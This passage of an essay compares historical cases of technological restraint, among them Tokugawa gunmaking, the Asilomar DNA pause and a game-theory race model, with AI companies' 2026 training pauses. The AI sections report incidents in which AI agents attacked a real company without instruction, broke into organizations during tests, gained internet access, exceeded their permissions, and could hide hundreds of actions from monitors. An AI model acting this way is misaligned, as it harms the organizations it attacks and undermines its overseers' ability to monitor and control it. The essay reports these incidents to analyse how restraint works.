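Historians disagree about how much China's technology stood still. China's population grew from roughly 100 million around 1100 to more than 400 million by 1850, which would have been impossible without new crops and better farming. Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century. Hartwell based his iron figure on tax records, and later historians have questioned it. If the Song peak was lower than he thought, the decline was smaller too. The old pattern ended in the nineteenth century,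 when defeats by industrial powers pushed the government to build modern arsenals and shipyards.

### Rome and the cost of solving problems

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules. The first additions usually bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and achieve less, and a society has to keep paying for all of them. If four additions each cost 10 units a year and bring benefits of 40, 20, 10 and 5, the third only breaks even and the fourth makes the society poorer. A society in that position has few reserves when the next crisis comes.

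Rome's early conquests paid for themselves in treasure. After expansion ended, emperors had to pay for the defense of a very long frontier out of yearly taxes. They stretched the money by putting less silver in the coins, which went from nearly pure silver under Augustus to less than 5 percent silver by about 270. Diocletian and his successors restored order with a larger army, a larger administration and heavier taxes. The last western emperor lost his throne in 476. In Britain, people went generations without making pottery on the wheel.

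The evidence for debased coins is excellent, because anyone can test the metal. But nobody has a good unit for complexity or its benefits, so the central claim that complexity brings diminishing returns is hard to test. Other historians put more weight on invasions, civil wars and disease. The most serious objection is that the eastern half of the empire had similar institutions and survived until 1453. Tainter answers that the east was richer, and that it survived the crisis of the seventh century by greatly simplifying its army and government. So a society can become less complex without disappearing, although the eastern empire had lost much of its territory by then.

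Tainter also noticed that a state with strong rivals can't safely simplify on its own, since a neighbor would take it over. It has to keep paying for its army even when it gets very little in return.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and within a few decades armies were using thousands of them. The Tokugawa family won control of the country in 1600, and from 1607 its government restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops. The design of Japanese guns then changed little for over two centuries.

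Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made famous the story that Japan gave up guns and went back to the sword. In his account, the samurai disliked guns because they let a peasant kill a trained warrior. Many people have since cited the story as proof that a society can reject a technology it already has.

Historians of Japan have criticized it heavily. Both sides used guns in the Shimabara Rebellion of 1637 and 1638, and local lords kept arsenals afterward. David Howell has shown that villagers also owned large numbers of guns, which they used to protect crops from wild boar and deer. The Japanese kept their guns but mostly stopped improving them. The records are good enough to make this criticism convincing.

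Peace explains the standstill better than distaste for guns does. Japan had one government and no large wars to fight, and the sea protected it from foreign armies, so better guns would have brought it little benefit. That changed in 1853, when the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. By 1868 Japanese armies were fighting another civil war with imported rifles.

### Seven months without some experiments

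In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from viruses that cause tumors in animals. The usual laboratory bacterium was related to ones that live in the human gut, so altered bacteria might spread if they escaped.

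About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger, while a few should wait. The pause had lasted about seven months, and no scientist is known to have broken it. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

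The evidence is very good, because participants recorded the meeting and wrote about it for decades, but they disagreed about what it proved. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the danger was imaginary. Other critics complained that scientists had decided the matter among themselves and left out weapons and ethics. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was secretly starting a program to use genetic engineering in biological weapons, so the pause didn't restrain everyone who could do the work.

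The agreement was unusually easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and nobody had a product to sell. Berg wrote in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder to reach now that so many biologists work for companies.

### Why rivals race even when both would rather slow down

Suppose two companies are developing the same risky technology. If both race, accidents and haste reduce their profits, so each would earn more if both slowed down. The table shows invented figures for one company's yearly profit, in billions of dollars.

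| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 10 | 4 |
| Company races | 13 | 8 |

The company earns more by racing whether the rival slows (13 instead of 10) or races (8 instead of 4). The same is true for the rival, so both race and earn 8, although both would prefer the 10 they would have earned if both had slowed. A promise to slow doesn't help, because each gains by breaking it. A fine of 5 billion for racing would help, because each would then earn more by slowing, whatever the other does.

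Now suppose racing against a slow rival earns only 9. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as it could be sure the other was doing the same, so inspectors might be enough, without fines. Much of the argument about voluntary restraint is about which of these two situations companies are in.

The number of parties also matters. If each party independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 86 percent with three parties and 36 percent with twenty.

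Restraint can fail quickly, as it did with poison gas. Several European powers agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread the gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain was using gas by September.

Assadi names three things that could stop competition from determining how the world develops: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a defensive advantage so large that a society can ignore its rivals. Tokugawa Japan had a single government and was protected by the sea, and the biologists of 1974 had coordination. Assadi also admits that some societies restrain themselves to their own disadvantage without any of these. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive.

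### AI companies slow down, a little

The leading AI companies have strong rivals and a lot to sell, so restraint is much harder for them than it was for the biologists. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI to improve more slowly. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One was the attack, and the other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

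The table lists the main pauses and delays of 2026.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models before release | Two weeks in August | Safety work after the July attack |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks in the summer | Its own models had broken into real organizations during tests |
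| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to October 1 | A research model had gained internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date reported | The model did not reliably stay within its permissions |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A precaution, with no particular incident |

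The companies reported the August pauses in posts, and Reuters reported the canceled release. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked, after sending teams of agents to look for ways out and fixing the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of that pause.

So harm did slow the pace, as the equilibrium reply predicts, and it did so within weeks. Anthropic's delay is more surprising because it came before any new harm, and *The Limits to Growth* said institutions almost never act that early. But smaller research projects continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, and the company had announced two new models three weeks earlier.

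The delay also offset little of the acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks and kept up the doubled pace for the rest of the year, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a year at the old pace.

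### Who refused, and who could check

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the September essay. President Trump did not, and the Associated Press reported at the end of September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. That week he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

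Amodei (2026) calls for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

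Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build a more powerful one. Its chief executive proposes a rule for the whole industry that starts at 60 to 90 days. There may be practical reasons to begin with a short trial, but the difference suggests that rivalry keeps the company from being as cautious on its own as it would like. Fudan University has summarized a report that reaches the same conclusion, that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

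OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as having "a real competitive cost". The company complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and it wants shared standards so that caution doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage. If that is the whole problem, inspectors might be enough to solve it.

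Inspection has started but is incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the evaluators have received less because the companies have trade secrets to protect. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

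A company can also gain from calling for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. This objection is a good reason to want public rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a bad idea. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the November delay was announced, though one day's price is weak evidence of what a delay costs.

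Rivalry with China may be a smaller obstacle to slowing American AI than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the American lead might hardly shrink. The argument is weaker for limits on computing power, which ChinaTalk expects to reduce America's lead. It also assumes that Chinese laboratories wouldn't advance on their own without newer American models to learn from.

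### Conditions that recur

In both older cases of restraint, few people had to agree and rivals could gain little. The Tokugawa government could act alone, and the biologists knew one another. Only a handful of companies lead in AI, which makes agreement easier, but each has strong rivals and large profits at stake.

Visible harm seems to help persuade people to hold back a technology, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked a real company, while the biologists acted on a danger they had only imagined. How much people have to give up also matters. The biologists postponed a few experiments for some months, and a government at peace lost very little by not improving its guns.

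Several of these stable periods depended on isolation and ended when outsiders arrived: British colonists in Tasmania, American warships in Japan and the armies of industrial powers in China. The world as a whole has no outsiders, so a global steady state could not end this way unless a new kind of actor, such as advanced AI, took that role.

This evidence comes from a handful of cases that people picked after they knew the outcome, such as Asilomar for successful restraint and poison gas for failure. We hear less about technologies that people quietly abandoned before they became important, and nobody has a full list of attempts from which to calculate a success rate. The conclusion also depends on when someone judges a case. In 1850 a historian could have described Japanese gunmaking as a stable equilibrium after more than two centuries, whereas the AI pauses are only a few months old.
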